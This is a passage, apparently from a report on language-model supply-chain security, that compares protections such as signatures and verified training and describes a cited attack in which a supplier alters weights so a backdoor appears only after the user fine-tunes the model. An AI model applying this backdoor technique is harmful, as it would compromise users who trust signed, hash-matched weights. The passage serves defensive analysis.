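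| Weights | Partly: show who supplied the model | Partly: catch changes after release | No | Yes, if the proof covers the delivered weights |

Verified training does not help in the first two rows because a model trained exactly as specified will still learn from poisoned data. A company that trains its own model can concentrate on those rows, but one that downloads a model depends on what the supplier can prove about all four.

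Careful testing of downloaded weights can also miss a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists an attack in which the supplier adjusts the weights before release so that a backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model. The file would match its hash, the signature would be valid, and the user's training data could be clean. To find such a backdoor, the user would have to test the model again after fine-tuning.
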